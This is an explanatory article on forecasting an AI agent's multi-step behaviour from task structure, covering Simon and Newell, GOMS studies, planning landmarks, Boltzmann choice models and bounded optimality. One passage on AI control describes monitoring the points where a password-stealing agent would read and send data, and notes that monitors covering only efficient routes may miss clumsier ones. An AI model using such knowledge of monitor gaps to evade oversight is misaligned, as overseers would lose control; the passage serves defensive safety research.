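# Predicting AI agent behaviour on multi-step tasks from task structure

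## What is being predicted and what a rational procedure is

Predicting an AI agent's behaviour from task structure means working out, from a description of the task alone, which steps a competent agent would take and in what order. An agent here is an AI system, usually a language model with tools, that takes a series of actions and receives the result of each. Herbert Simon and Allen Newell developed much of this approach from the late 1950s onwards to explain how people solve puzzles, prove theorems and play chess.

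Suppose someone tells a coding agent to fix a bug that makes a shop's website show delivery dates one day too early. An automated test fails because of the bug. Before the agent starts, an analyst writes down its likely steps. The agent will search the code for the function that computes delivery dates, read the file and run the failing test to see the error. It will change a few lines and run the test again. Then it will run the remaining tests, in case the change broke something else, and report back.

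The analyst has never watched this agent and derives the list from the task. The agent cannot change a line it has not found, and a test can only confirm a fix that already exists. Some items on the list are safer predictions than others. The agent has to find the function before editing it, but running the failing test first is only prudent, and a confident agent might skip it.

### Terms

The analyst starts by describing the task environment, which consists of the states the task can be in, the available actions, the constraints and the goal. The description leaves out who performs the task. Here the states are the possible contents of the code base, the actions are the commands the agent can issue, a constraint might be a rule against editing the test, and the goal is a correct delivery date. Task analysis means working out from that description which subgoals and actions the goal requires,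 and in what order.

The harness, the software that gives a model its tools, instructions and action loop, determines part of the task environment. If the harness has no command for running tests, three steps on the analyst's list no longer apply.

One run of the agent produces a trajectory, the sequence of states and actions from start to finish. Its written record is a trace. The agent's policy is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state, and an optimal policy uses only actions that best serve the goal. Lewis, Howes and Singh (2014), in *Computational Rationality*, define these terms formally for use in psychology, and the definitions carry over to machines. They write the history up to time t as alternating observations (o) and actions (a):

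h_t = o_0, a_0, o_1, a_1, …, o_t

A policy gives a probability for each possible next action after any such history. The environment gives a probability for each possible next observation, given the history and the action just taken. Multiplying these probabilities along a run gives the probability of the whole trajectory. Since the history includes everything the agent has seen, the definition also covers agents that learn or change plans midway.

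### Three things to forecast

An analyst might try to forecast the agent's next action, the order of its subgoals, or whether it will succeed in the end.

A next-action forecast estimates the agent's policy at one point, such as what it will do just after reading a file. A forecast of subgoal order is looser. For example, a forecaster might predict that the agent will locate the faulty function before it edits anything, whatever searches it uses to find it. That looseness helps on long runs. A forecaster who names the next action correctly 95% of the time would get every step of a 40-step run right only about 13% of the time, if the misses are independent. A forecast of four or five subgoals in order can still be right even if many of the individual actions are unexpected.

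Final success depends on the agent's skill, and a description of the task gives no information about that skill. Two agents may both search, edit and test in the expected order, and one may still write a faulty patch. Prediction from task structure is therefore limited to next actions and the order of subgoals.

### The ant on the beach

The best-known statement of the idea is Simon's (1969) description of an ant walking home across a beach, in *The Psychology of Thinking*, a chapter of *The Sciences of the Artificial*. The ant climbs a small dune at an angle, goes around a pebble, stops, and sets off again. In a sketch, its path looks irregular and hard to describe. A friend who saw only the sketch might think it showed the track of a skier on a rocky slope, or of a boat sailing upwind among shoals.

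Simon attributes the complexity of the ant's path to the surface of the beach. The ant has a rough sense of where home is and a few simple ways of dealing with obstacles. Another small creature with the same home might well leave a very similar track.

Simon offered this as an empirical hypothesis, then restated it with "man" in place of "ant" and two reservations. He limited the claim to thinking, and he preferred to count a person's store of memories as part of the environment. The second reservation is a large concession, because it means a forecaster also needs to know what the person has learned. For a language model, that would include habits from training.

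Even the ant's path depends on some facts about ants. The ant cannot see far, and Simon notes that it is easily trapped into deep detours. An analyst with an aerial photograph would draw a shorter route than the ant walks.

### Finding the solver by elimination

Newell and Simon turned this into a research method in their 1972 book *Human Problem Solving*, which Lewis and colleagues quote. They set out to understand what the task demands so as to learn "by elimination" which aspects of behaviour come from the problem solver's psychology. Lewis and colleagues give the example of a chess endgame. The position and the goal of winning explain a player's correct moves, but only something about the player can explain errors or a consistent preference among equally good moves.

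Simon and Newell (1971), in *Human Problem Solving*, an article based on the book's last chapter, work through a puzzle in which each letter stands for a different digit:

DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT, with D = 5

There are 362,880 ways to assign the nine remaining digits, yet many people finish in ten minutes or less. They do it by working on whichever column has the fewest possibilities left:

1. In the right-hand column, 5 + 5 gives 10, so T = 0 with 1 to carry.
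2. In the column O + E = O, adding E leaves O unchanged. E must be 0 or 9, and T has taken 0, so E = 9.
3. That column also carries 1, so in the left-hand column 5 + G + 1 = R, which makes R at least 7. The column L + L + 1 makes R odd. As 9 has gone, R = 7.
4. A + A must end in 9, which needs a carry of 1, so A = 4. To produce that carry, L = 8.
5. G is then 1, which leaves 2, 3 and 6 for the letters N, B and O.

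Simon and Newell report that the people who solved the puzzle filled in the letters in roughly this order. The prediction assumes a solver that works one step at a time, makes no errors, and always takes the most constrained column. Such a solver has to follow this order. An AI agent with a code interpreter could instead write a short program that tries every assignment in seconds, and its trajectory would be one script and one answer. The puzzle is the same, but the trajectory differs because the agent can run code, which a person with a pencil cannot do.

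The article also gives an example of behaviour that remains after elimination. The psychologist Adriaan de Groot found that chess players follow one line of moves until they reach a position they can judge, then return to the starting position and try another line. The game does not require this. A search that kept a list of promising positions and moved between them would be more efficient but would need more short-term memory than people have. Simon and Newell therefore attribute the pattern to the limits of human memory.

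They argue more generally that an adaptive system's behaviour reflects the demands of its task, and that the system's limits show only when the task tests them. If that is right, task analysis should predict behaviour best on work well within an agent's abilities, and less well as the work gets harder.

### Newell's principle of rationality

Predicting an agent's behaviour from its task requires a rule that connects goals to actions. Newell (1980) proposed one in *The Knowledge Level*. Under his principle of rationality, an agent will select an action if it knows that the action will lead to one of its goals. An observer who knows the agent's goals and what the agent knows about its surroundings can work out what to do in its place, without a model of its internal processing.

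Here, to "select" an action means to include it in a set of candidates. If two actions both lead to the goal, both are in the set. If the agent has two goals, Newell keeps the actions that serve both. In the bug example, the agent could reproduce the error with the existing test or with a small script of its own, and the principle alone allows either. If the agent also has a general goal of saving effort, only the existing test remains in the set. The principle does not define a best action, so assuming it is weaker than assuming an optimal policy.

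Newell did not think any extension of the principle could settle every case, and he called this kind of description radically incomplete. He illustrated this with Frank Stockton's story *The Lady, or the Tiger?*, in which a princess signals to her lover which of two doors to open. Behind one is a tiger, and behind the other is a rival whom he will have to marry. An observer who knew everything the princess knows still could not say which door she chose, because her goals conflict and she has no ranking between them. A coding agent told to make every test pass and to preserve the program's existing behaviour is in a similar position if one of the tests contradicts that behaviour.

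### Substantive and procedural rationality

"Rational" can describe an outcome or a way of reaching it, and the two meanings can lead to different forecasts. Simon (1976), in *From substantive to procedural rationality*, calls behaviour substantively rational when it is appropriate to achieving given goals within given conditions and constraints. By this definition, the rational act depends only on the actor's goals and environment. Simon's example is finding the cheapest diet that meets a set of nutritional requirements at known prices, a linear programming problem with one correct answer regardless of who solves it.

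Behaviour is procedurally rational when it results from appropriate deliberation, so the method matters, including how much computation it takes. A computer could in principle find a travelling salesman's shortest tour through many cities by listing every tour, but the number of tours grows far too quickly with the number of cities for this to be practical. Simon concludes that a theory of rationality for such problems has to be about efficient ways of finding good solutions.

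Someone who already knew the cause of the delivery-date bug could fix it with a single edit to the right line. The agent does nearly everything else in the trajectory, including searching, reading and testing, because it does not know where the fault is or whether its repair works. If an analyst includes that ignorance among the given conditions, searching becomes substantively rational too. Even then, the agent may lack the time or memory to work out the ideal search, and a good rule of thumb may serve it better than trying to compute it.

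A rational procedure is the sequence or rule of action that best serves the goal, given the task and any stated limits on the agent. It is an optimal policy when no limits are stated, and otherwise the best the agent can do within those limits, which Lewis and colleagues call computational rationality.

### What the method offers and what it assumes

A forecast made this way needs no earlier observation of the agent. Newell saw that this would be useful for designing AI systems whose internal mechanisms nobody had yet specified. It is just as useful for an unreleased model or a task that no agent has tried.

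In exchange, the analyst has to assume the agent's goal, its knowledge and its competence, and any of these can be wrong.

The goal needs the most care. Newell says that an observer can infer goals from behaviour, but an analyst who does so loses part of the advantage of predicting without observation. With enough freedom to invent preferences, an analyst can also make any sequence of actions look rational afterwards, so a forecast can be proved wrong only if the analyst fixes the goal before seeing the behaviour. Newell objects to theories that assign an agent a complete set of preferences over all its options, because they no longer connect actions to goals through knowledge of the task.

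A different problem is that Newell assumes an agent knows everything that follows from what it knows. He accepts that this assumption works poorly for predicting what someone will deduce from unfamiliar mathematical axioms in a short time, but works well for predicting whether they can find their own bedroom.

Competence can fail even on easy tasks. Simon describes experiments in which people guess the next symbol in a random sequence that is 70% one symbol and 30% another. Always guessing the common symbol would be right 70% of the time. Most people look for a pattern and guess each symbol about as often as it appears, so they are right only 58% of the time. Chater (2025), in *Foundations of Rationality*, describes a growing list of such violations of rationality. He also leaves open whether formal theories of rationality are needed to explain language models, whose reasoning abilities emerge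 from training on vast amounts of text.

Several methods may also suit the same task. In comments on a set of psychology papers, Newell (1972) warned that one person may tackle the same basic task in radically different ways, depending on the goal, background knowledge and minor details of the payoff. He still thought that the goal, the task environment and the person's processing limits would leave only a few likely methods. Identifying which one a person used took careful experimental design or later analysis of the performance. On that view, a forecast for a coding agent should often be a short list of procedures with a probability for each.

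### Why safety researchers want such forecasts

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, includes the problem in its research agenda under the heading "Bounded Rationality". It wants to predict how powerful AI systems will behave in a range of scenarios. According to AISI's *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, the best current guesses combine:

- extrapolation from the behaviour of existing, less capable models;
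- optimal strategies for agents with unlimited computing power, in a Nash equilibrium (a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing theirs alone);
- optimal strategies for agents with limited computing power.

AISI asks whether behavioural economics or another field could offer an approach that predicts meaningfully different behaviour. It asks this because researchers need to know how an AI's limits will affect its actions to tell whether proposed control and alignment techniques will work.

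Extrapolation relies on observations of earlier models, and it is least reliable when a new model can do things that the earlier ones could not. The two optimal-play calculations instead start from the structure of the situation. AISI has in mind strategic settings with more than one player. Fixing a bug involves no opponent, so the unlimited calculation reduces to finding an optimal policy.

Such calculations could help with control, which means using an AI system safely even if its goals are bad. An analyst can suppose a harmful goal and work out which steps it would require. An agent trying to steal a company's passwords would have to read them somewhere and send them somewhere, and the company can monitor both points before any agent tries this. The calculation for limited agents is also useful, because a monitor that covers only the most efficient route may miss a less capable agent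 that takes a clumsier one.

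## From a task to a predicted sequence of steps

An analyst turns a task into a forecast by listing the states and actions, marking what each action requires, working out which subgoals the goal depends on, and searching for the best path. The following puzzle is small enough to work through by hand.

An agent stands on an open grid and can see all of it. A key lies two squares right and one square up from the agent, and a locked door is two squares right of the key. The agent can move one square up, down, left or right. It picks up the key by moving onto the key's square and opens the door by moving into it while holding the key. The goal is to open the door in as few moves as possible.

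### States, actions and preconditions

A state must record everything that affects what the agent can do next. In the puzzle, this is the agent's square and whether it has the key. The key matters because an agent beside the door can open it only with the key.

Positions are written as (across, up). The agent starts at (0,0), the key is at (2,1) and the door is at (4,1). The actions are the four moves. A precondition is something that must be true for an action to work. The only one that matters here is that the agent must have the key to move into the door.

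Real tasks have many more preconditions, and some concern what the agent knows. The coding agent fixing delivery dates cannot edit the faulty line until it has found it, so its state has to include which files it has read.

### Subgoals and their order

The analyst then works backwards from the goal. The door opens only for an agent with the key, and the only key is at (2,1). Getting the key is therefore a subgoal in every successful run.

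*Ordered Landmarks in Planning* (2011) defines a landmark, a term from planning research, as a fact that must be true at some point in every plan that solves the task. Two facts have a necessary order if the first must be true immediately before the second can become true. For example, an agent must have the key immediately before it can open the door.

The prediction "key before door" assumes very little about the agent. Even an agent that wanders around the grid for fifty moves has to fetch the key before it can open the door. The prediction is certain as long as the agent succeeds and the analyst has described the puzzle correctly. If the analyst overlooked a spare key, the prediction that the agent visits (2,1) could be wrong.

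The order is often only partial. If the door had two locks with different keys, the agent would need both keys before opening it, but could collect them in either order.

*Ordered Landmarks in Planning* also describes "reasonable" orders, which make intuitive sense but can be ignored by a successful plan. Running the failing test before editing the code is similarly sensible but optional, so an analyst should list such steps separately from the necessary ones.

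On large tasks, the list of necessary steps will usually be incomplete because most programs look for only some of the landmarks. According to *The More the Merrier* (2020), finding every landmark and its place in the order is as hard as deciding whether any plan exists, a problem with no known efficient general solution. The method also doesn't help predict what an agent will do on an impossible task. If the only key were behind the locked door, there would be no successful plan to analyse, and the agent might search, give up or ask for help.

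### Searching for the best path

The analyst turns the states and actions into a Markov decision process by adding a rule for what each action leads to and a reward or penalty for each step. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. The solution is an optimal policy.

In the puzzle, every move costs 1. Let V(s) be the smallest number of moves needed to finish from state s. V is 0 once the door is open. In any other state,

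V(s) = 1 + the smallest V among the states that one move can reach.

An action is optimal if it leads to a state with that smallest value. Working back from the door gives these results:

| Agent's square | Has key? | Moves left | Optimal actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | No | 5 | Up or right |
| (1,0) | No | 4 | Up or right |
| (2,0) | No | 3 | Up |
| (0,1) | No | 4 | Right |
| (1,1) | No | 3 | Right |
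| (2,1) | Yes | 2 | Right |
| (3,1) | Yes | 1 | Right |

Working out a value for every state would be wasteful on a larger grid. If each action has only one possible outcome, the analyst can instead use a search method such as A*. It first explores the states with the lowest total of the path length so far and the estimated length remaining. If the estimate is never too high, the first complete path that A* selects is a shortest one.

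A suitable estimate for the puzzle is the distance to the key plus the distance from the key to the door. The starting state scores 0 + 5 = 5. A move to the left takes 1 step and leaves an estimated 6, so the resulting state scores 1 + 6 = 7. A* does not explore further in that direction while states that score 5 remain.

The shortest solution takes five moves, and there are three ways to do it. The agent can reach the key by going up-right-right, right-up-right or right-right-up, then move right twice more. If the door were unlocked, there would be five shortest paths. The lock rules out the two that pass below the key and go up later.

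Standard A* stops after finding one shortest path, which is enough for an agent that only needs to open the door. A forecaster has to keep searching until it has found all three, or it will assign too much probability to one path.

### What to do with ties

The analyst must now divide the probability among the three paths. A simple rule is to split it evenly between the optimal actions in each state. At (0,0), up and right each get 1/2. An agent that goes up has no further choice, so up-right-right has probability 1/2. An agent that goes right reaches (1,0), where up and right again get 1/2 each, so right-up-right and right-right-up each have probability 1/4.

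Another rule is to treat whole paths equally. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) develops a method that assigns probabilities to complete sequences of decisions and makes paths with equal reward equally likely. Each of the three paths would then get 1/3, and the probability that the agent goes up first would fall from 1/2 to 1/3.

The puzzle provides no reason to prefer either rule. Real agents might also strongly favour one path, for example by always moving sideways first, and an analyst could learn this only by observing them. "Key before door" holds for any agent that succeeds, and "five moves" holds for any agent that takes a shortest path. Predicting which of the three paths an agent will take is close to guessing, so scorers should not treat a wrong path like a wrong prediction about the key.

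### Two other ways to write down the analysis

A Markov decision process describes the possible actions and their outcomes, and a search must then find a procedure. Hierarchical task networks and GOMS start from procedures that people already know.

| Formalism | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Markov decision process | States, actions, the results of actions, rewards | An optimal policy, or a best path if outcomes are certain |
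| Hierarchical task network | Tasks to accomplish, a starting state, known ways of breaking tasks down | A sequence of executable actions |
| GOMS | Goals, operators, methods, selection rules | A sequence of operators and an estimate of the time it takes |

A hierarchical task network (HTN) contains compound tasks, which the planner must break down, and primitive tasks, which the agent can carry out directly. A method replaces a compound task with smaller ones, sometimes in a fixed order. As *Formalisms for Robotic Mission Specification and Execution* (2026) explains, the planner repeats this until only primitive tasks are left. In the puzzle, "open the door" could become "fetch the key" and "go to the door", and each of those could become a series of moves.

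*Introduction to AI Planning* (2024) describes the HTN planner's aim as finding actions that accomplish the given tasks, whereas an ordinary search would accept any actions that reach a goal state. This makes planning easier on familiar work, but it also means that an HTN cannot predict a route its author did not think of. If the door had a gap beside it, an agent might walk through the gap, but an HTN written to use the key would still send it to (2,1).

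GOMS stands for goals, operators, methods and selection rules. Stuart Card, Thomas Moran and Allen Newell developed it in the 1970s at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center to predict how people use computers. Operators are basic actions such as pressing a key or looking at the screen. Methods are learned sequences of operators and subgoals, and selection rules determine which method a person uses when more than one would work.

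*A Guide to GOMS Model Usability Evaluation using NGOMSL* (Kieras, 1996) compares file handling on the Macintosh and PC-DOS. A Macintosh user moves a file by dragging its icon to the new location, while a PC-DOS user has to copy the file and then delete the original. Kieras needed 3 methods with 18 steps in total to describe moving and deleting files and directories on the Macintosh, and 12 methods with 68 steps for PC-DOS. The goals were identical, so the difference comes from the actions each system offers. Changing an AI agent's harness can alter its predicted steps in the same way.

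### Predicting how people edit text

The first detailed tests of such predictions were with people. *Studies in the Psychology of Computer Text Editing Systems* (Card, 1978) reports an experiment with four Xerox employees who had used an editor called POET daily for at least a year. They worked through an 11-page memo with 73 corrections marked in red. In some sessions they made the corrections, and in others they only had to find and mark each line that needed correcting.

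POET worked on one line at a time, so users first had to get to the right line. They could press the line-feed key repeatedly to move down, or type some of the text they were looking for. Less common methods included typing the number of lines to jump. Once there, they had a choice of commands for changing the text.

Each person had a clear default method. Always predicting that method was correct for about 68% of choices of how to reach a line and 84% of choices of how to change it. With two to four selection rules per person, accuracy for reaching a line rose to about 90%. A typical rule was to press line feed if the target was fewer than five lines away and otherwise to search for the text.

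These rules made sense given the equipment. Each press of the line-feed key printed another line, which took longer on a paper terminal than on a screen. One person who used both usually typed the number of lines to jump when on the paper terminal and pressed line feed when on the screen.

The 90% figure is still not a pure test of prediction from task structure, because Card derived each person's rules from the same choices he used to score them, and could identify a person's default only by watching that person work. The task explains why a user would change method as the distance grew, but not the exact distance at which they would change. On the screen terminal, two users stopped relying on line feed at five lines, and a third kept using it up to ten.

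Card also modelled a screen-based editor in which users pointed at text with a mouse. Some steps in this model were random, such as whether the user checked the result, so it could produce several sequences for the same edit. Card ran it 100 times for each of 28 edits and compared the results with what one user did. Even for inserting a single character, the 100 runs produced 14 different sequences, and the most common appeared only 17 times.

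The user completed 21 of the edits without a mistake. For about half of these, one of the predicted sequences matched her actions exactly, and the sequences she used were about as common as the model predicted. None of the predictions matched her actions on the seven edits in which she made a mistake. The model did not cover what a user does after an error. Turning the closest prediction into her actual sequence took about one change for every four steps on the correct edits, and about one change for every step on the edits with mistakes.

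### Project Ernestine

*Project Ernestine* (Gray, John and Atwood, 1993) tested GOMS on a decision with money at stake. New England Telephone was considering new workstations for the operators who handle collect calls, calling cards and similar services. They could display a full screen of information faster and removed at least one keystroke from 10 of the 15 types of call in the study. A simple calculation based on these savings predicted that calls would be 18.6% shorter.

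Gray and colleagues modelled an example of each type of call on both workstations. They took the steps for the existing workstation from videotapes and those for the new one from the manufacturer's specifications, without seeing any operator use it. Their version of GOMS accounts for operators listening, typing and reading at the same time. The length of a call depends on its critical path, which is the longest chain of steps that have to wait for one another. The models predicted that calls would take 0.63 seconds longer on average with the new workstation, weighting each type of call by how often it occurs.

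The telephone company ran a four-month field trial in parallel. It put 24 experienced operators on each workstation and matched the two groups on working schedule and average time per call. The main analysis covered 72,390 calls. After the first month, when the operators had got used to the new equipment, calls took 0.65 seconds (about 3.4%) longer on the new workstation. Gray and colleagues estimated the cost at almost $2 million a year.

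The models also explained the result. In a typical calling-card call, the new workstation removed two keystrokes from the start, but this saved no time because the operator was busy greeting the caller and listening then anyway. It added one keystroke at the end, which delayed the call. It also took 0.57 seconds longer to show the first line of information, which operators needed before greeting the caller.

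The averages of 0.63 and 0.65 seconds are close largely because errors in both directions cancelled out, so they overstate how accurate the individual predictions were. The models got the direction of the difference right for 12 of the 15 types of call. For eight types, the predicted length was wrong by more than 20%, the limit that earlier GOMS studies treated as acceptable, according to *Evaluating the Viability of Additive Models to Predict Task Completion Time* (2026).

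The Project Ernestine trial measured how long calls took, not which steps the operators chose. There was usually only one correct way to handle a call, so the models needed no selection rules. The trial is therefore good evidence that an analyst can work out the consequences of a known procedure, but much weaker evidence that an analyst can predict which procedure someone will use. Card's experiments are more relevant to predicting that choice.

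Both studies were limited to practised people doing routine work. The telephone operators had at least two years of experience, and Card describes his users as recalling a method that was almost certain to work rather than searching for one. Card, Moran and Newell call their model an approximation particularly suited to skilled behaviour in *The GOMS Model of Manuscript Editing*. An AI agent running a familiar cycle of edits and tests is in a similar position, but these studies offer little support for predicting in detail the steps of an agent looking for an unfamiliar fault.

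### Where the construction breaks

**Open-ended goals.** If the coding agent is told to "improve the website", no particular state counts as finished, so the analyst has nothing to work backwards from. The analyst could substitute a measurable goal, such as faster page loading, but the forecast would then depend on that guess. GOMS does not solve this problem. Kieras says that it can begin only after a separate task analysis has identified the user's goals, which he says is often difficult.

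The puzzle becomes harder if the key is hidden until the agent reaches the right square. Suppose the agent knows that the key is equally likely to be at (2,1), as before, or one square to its left. Checking the left square first takes seven moves in total wherever the key is. Checking (2,1) first takes five moves if the key is there and 13 if it is not, an average of nine, so the agent should go left first.

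An analyst who can see the key at (2,1) would be wrong to predict that a perfectly rational agent will move up or right. Going to (2,1) first is the better choice only if the agent thinks there is more than a 75% chance that the key is there. The forecast therefore has to start from what the agent believes about the grid, which is harder to establish than where the key is. The prediction that the agent will get the key before opening the door holds wherever it goes first.

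**Several valid methods.** Ties between paths are easy to list in the puzzle, but in a real task two equally good methods may have almost no steps in common. A coding agent could correct the date calculation or replace it with a function from an existing library. An HTN can contain both methods but still needs a way to choose between them. Planners often take the first method on the list that fits, as Hsiao, Roberts and Smith (2025) note in *Procedural Knowledge Improves Agentic LLM Workflows*. The order of the list is not evidence of which method an agent prefers. GOMS chooses between methods using selection rules, which Card had to find by observing people.

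The analyst also decides how finely to divide the task. John, Vera and colleagues (2002), in *Automating CPM-GOMS*, say that the right level of detail depends on the predictions required, and that an analyst can stop at any level. Their software works out how low-level steps overlap, which used to take experts hours for each minute of activity. The analyst still has to write the task breakdown it starts from.

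The choice of what counts as a step can create or remove ties. If the steps in the puzzle are "fetch the key" and "open the door", there is one possible sequence and the forecast looks perfect. If the steps are moves, three sequences tie. Suppose instead that the agent can only turn left, turn right or step forward, and that it starts facing up. Going up first takes six actions and the other two paths take eight, so the tie disappears. If the agent starts facing right, all three paths take seven actions and the tie returns.

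Step size also affects a forecast that splits probability evenly between actions. Suppose a coding agent can look for a function with any of three search commands or by listing the files in a folder. If each command counts as a separate action, searching gets a probability of 3/4. If the three search commands count as one action, searching gets 1/2, even though the agent and the task are the same.

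Card compared models of text editing at several levels of detail, from a single step for a whole correction down to individual glances and bursts of typing. He tested them on one secretary's work, leaving out the 25 of 70 corrections in which she made an error. In most of the models, the predicted frequencies of steps and of transitions between steps correlated above 0.99 with the observed frequencies. The correlations fell to between 0.62 and 0.90 in the finer models that also had to predict extra glances at the manuscript, because Card could not find what triggered those glances. The finer models were no better at predicting how long a correction would take.

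An analyst should fix the list of steps before seeing any of the agent's behaviour, and choose a level of detail at which each one can be justified from the task.

### Predicting a procedure and supplying one

Developers can also give a task analysis to the agent as instructions. Hsiao and colleagues, at the US Naval Research Laboratory, did this with HTNs and language models. Their system gave the model one subtask at a time and checked that it was complete before moving on.

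One test gave the agent 43 trip-planning requests, each requiring it to choose an outbound flight, a return flight and a hotel, in that order. With a network written by a person, GPT-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, chose the right outbound flight in 81% of cases and completed all three choices in 40%. Without the network, it never chose the right outbound flight. On a block-stacking puzzle, its success rate was 70% with the network and below 5% without it.

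These results show that the procedures were useful, but they do not show that task analysis predicts what an agent will do, because the system gave the agent the steps in the network's order. The runs without a network are more relevant to prediction, although Hsiao and colleagues measured success and did not compare the agents' steps with a forecast.

In those runs, GPT-oss-120b sometimes read the request and the problem description, then kept rereading both until it reached the limit of 100 steps. It needed to copy what it had read into a file of notes, which served as its short-term memory. An analyst would probably have predicted the first two readings, but would then have expected the agent to take notes and start on the problem. The right procedure was not hard to derive from the task. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, used the problem descriptions to write networks that also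 improved success on the block-stacking puzzle. GPT-oss-120b is much weaker than the best models of late 2026, which may be less likely to get stuck this way.

To test a prediction fairly, the analyst has to write it down before the run and keep it out of the agent's prompt and harness. Many coding harnesses include instructions such as "run the tests before you finish". The analyst can use such an instruction to make a forecast, but if the agent then runs the tests, it may be doing so only because it was told to.

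## Adding the agent's limits to the prediction

An optimal policy never takes a wrong action, so a forecast built from one gives every wrong action a probability of zero. Real agents make mistakes, and a single mistake proves the forecast wrong. The forecast can also leave out steps that are sensible only because the agent is limited. For example, a coding agent that can hold only part of a code base in its context should take notes on the files it reads, which an agent with unlimited memory has no reason to do.

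*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025) uses a task for which the optimal behaviour of an agent without limits is a poor forecast of what a real agent will do. A language model has to build the tallest tower it can from two of the available blocks. It can measure any block as often as it likes, but the readings have a typical error of 10%. Only the tower's height is scored, so extra readings carry no penalty. Each one makes the choice of blocks slightly more reliable, so an agent without limits would never stop measuring.

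In one run with four blocks, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, took three more readings of each of the two that looked tallest, and stacked those two. It built the tallest possible tower in 12 actions. An analyst can correctly predict from the task that the agent will measure before it builds, but also needs to know something about the agent to predict when it will stop measuring.

### Noisy choice

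The simplest correction allows for mistakes but makes costly ones rarer than cheap ones. Under the Boltzmann rule, the probability of an action depends on its value:

P(a) is proportional to exp(βQ(a))

Q(a) is how well the agent can do if it takes action a and then continues as well as possible. β sets how strongly the agent favours actions with higher Q. To get probabilities, the analyst calculates exp(βQ) for every available action and divides each result by their sum.

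Suppose an agent can take a route of 5 steps or one of 7, and the value of a route is minus its length. At β = 1, the probability that the agent takes the shorter route is 1/(1 + e⁻²), or 0.88. At β = 0.5, it is 0.73. At β = 0, the agent chooses at random, and as β grows, its behaviour approaches an optimal policy. The table gives the probability of the shorter route for three pairs of routes.

| β | 5 or 6 steps | 5 or 7 steps | 5 or 9 steps |
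|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.98 | over 0.99 |

The rule needs only one number for the agent, which an analyst can estimate from a modest record of past choices. But only the difference in value affects the prediction. At β = 1, the rule gives the shorter route an 88% chance whether the choice is between 5 and 7 steps or between 105 and 107, even though the difference is much harder to notice in the second case. Adding a second 7-step route lowers the probability of the 5-step route from 88% to 79%, so the forecast depends on how the analyst divides up the options, as it does with even splitting.

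Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, point out a more serious flaw in the Boltzmann rule. It uses the true value of each action and ignores how hard that value is to work out. They imagine an agent that prefers an orange star to a blue one. When the path to the orange star becomes harder to find, without getting longer, the agent goes to the blue star. The rule cannot account for this change, and an analyst who relied on it might wrongly conclude that the agent's preference had changed.

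### Limited search

Jacob and colleagues therefore model the search itself. They assume that the agent plans with a particular search method and stops after some number of steps, which they call its inference budget. The budget is "latent" because the analyst cannot observe it and has to infer it from past actions. The procedure is as follows:

1. Choose a search method that can stop at any point and still recommend an action. Computer scientists call this an anytime algorithm.
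2. Run the search on each situation in the agent's record, noting what it recommends after each additional step.
3. Find the mix of budgets that makes the recorded actions most likely. If the agent's goal is unknown, estimate the value it places on each outcome at the same time.
4. In a new situation, run the search again and average its recommendations, weighted by that mix.

The forecast is

P(a | s) = Σ_b p(b) P_b(a | s)

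where p(b) is the probability that the agent plans for b steps, and P_b(a | s) is the probability of action a in state s after b steps of search. Each step of the search builds on the one before, so a single long run supplies the results for all the shorter budgets.

Suppose a corridor in a maze looks like the quickest way out but ends in a wall eight squares away. An agent that looks three moves ahead will enter the corridor, but one that looks ten moves ahead will find the wall and avoid it. If the agent's record suggests that it looks three moves ahead 30% of the time and ten moves ahead otherwise, the predicted probability that it enters the corridor is 0.3. If the wall were two squares away, the agent would find it at either depth, and the probability would be 0. The Boltzmann rule gives the same forecast for both mazes, because stepping into the corridor and straight back out adds two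 moves in each.

Jacob and colleagues tested the method on mazes, a language game and chess. The figures below are the percentages of correct predictions.

| Test | Alternative model | Alternative | Latent budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated mazes | Boltzmann rule | 20 | 44 |
| Language game, players grouped by skill | Boltzmann rule | 83.9 | 84.0 |
| Language game, rounds grouped by difficulty | Boltzmann rule | 83.5 | 82.7 |
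| Chess, players grouped by rating | Tree search with a fitted exploration setting | 43.77 | 44.17 |

The large gain in the mazes comes from five simulated agents, which had budgets of 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 moves of lookahead. Jacob and colleagues generated the agents' moves with the same model they then fitted to those moves. The method recovered the five budgets almost perfectly, whereas the Boltzmann fit found no significant difference between the agents. This shows that the method works when its assumptions are true, but it is not evidence that real agents plan this way.

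The language game data came from 948 games between people, in which one player described one of three colours and the other had to pick it out. The budget was the number of steps of reasoning about how the other player would interpret a description. Adding it did not clearly improve accuracy, because a model with no such reasoning already identified the intended colour 83.3% of the time. The inferred budgets were still plausible, since the weakest players seemed to describe colours literally and the extra reasoning appeared only in the hardest rounds.

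In chess, a neural network trained to imitate human moves predicted 42.06% of moves without any search. Adding search with an inferred budget raised this by about two percentage points, but beat the alternative search model by only 0.4 points. Most of the accuracy therefore came from imitation. The inferred budgets rose with the player's rating, the opponent's rating and the time allowed per move. According to MIT News' *To build a better AI helper, start by modeling the irrational behavior*, the idea came from earlier studies in which chess players spent less time on simple moves and stronger players planned for longer in difficult games.

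None of the three tests used a language-model agent. To apply the method to one, an analyst would need a search procedure whose partial results resemble the model's choices. Counting the tokens (short pieces of text) that a model writes while reasoning is not enough, because a model can write more without looking further ahead.

### The best program for a limited machine

A more general approach is to describe the agent's machinery and work out the best use of it. Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, start from the same premise as Simon, that working out the best action takes time. No agent can therefore take the best action at every instant in a non-trivial environment.

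An agent could calculate how long to think about each decision, but that calculation also takes time, and Russell and Subramanian note that it is often harder than the original decision. They avoid this problem by looking for the best program instead of the best action. An agent is bounded-optimal if its program does at least as well in its environment as any other program its hardware could run.

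Lewis and colleagues built computational rationality on this definition. An analyst supplies three inputs:

- a bounded machine M, with its possible observations and actions and the set of programs it can run;
- an adaptation environment, meaning the situations that shaped the agent's behaviour;
- a utility function U, which gives a score to each history of observations and actions.

The output is the program P* with the highest expected score:

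P* = argmax E[U(h)], over all programs P that M can run

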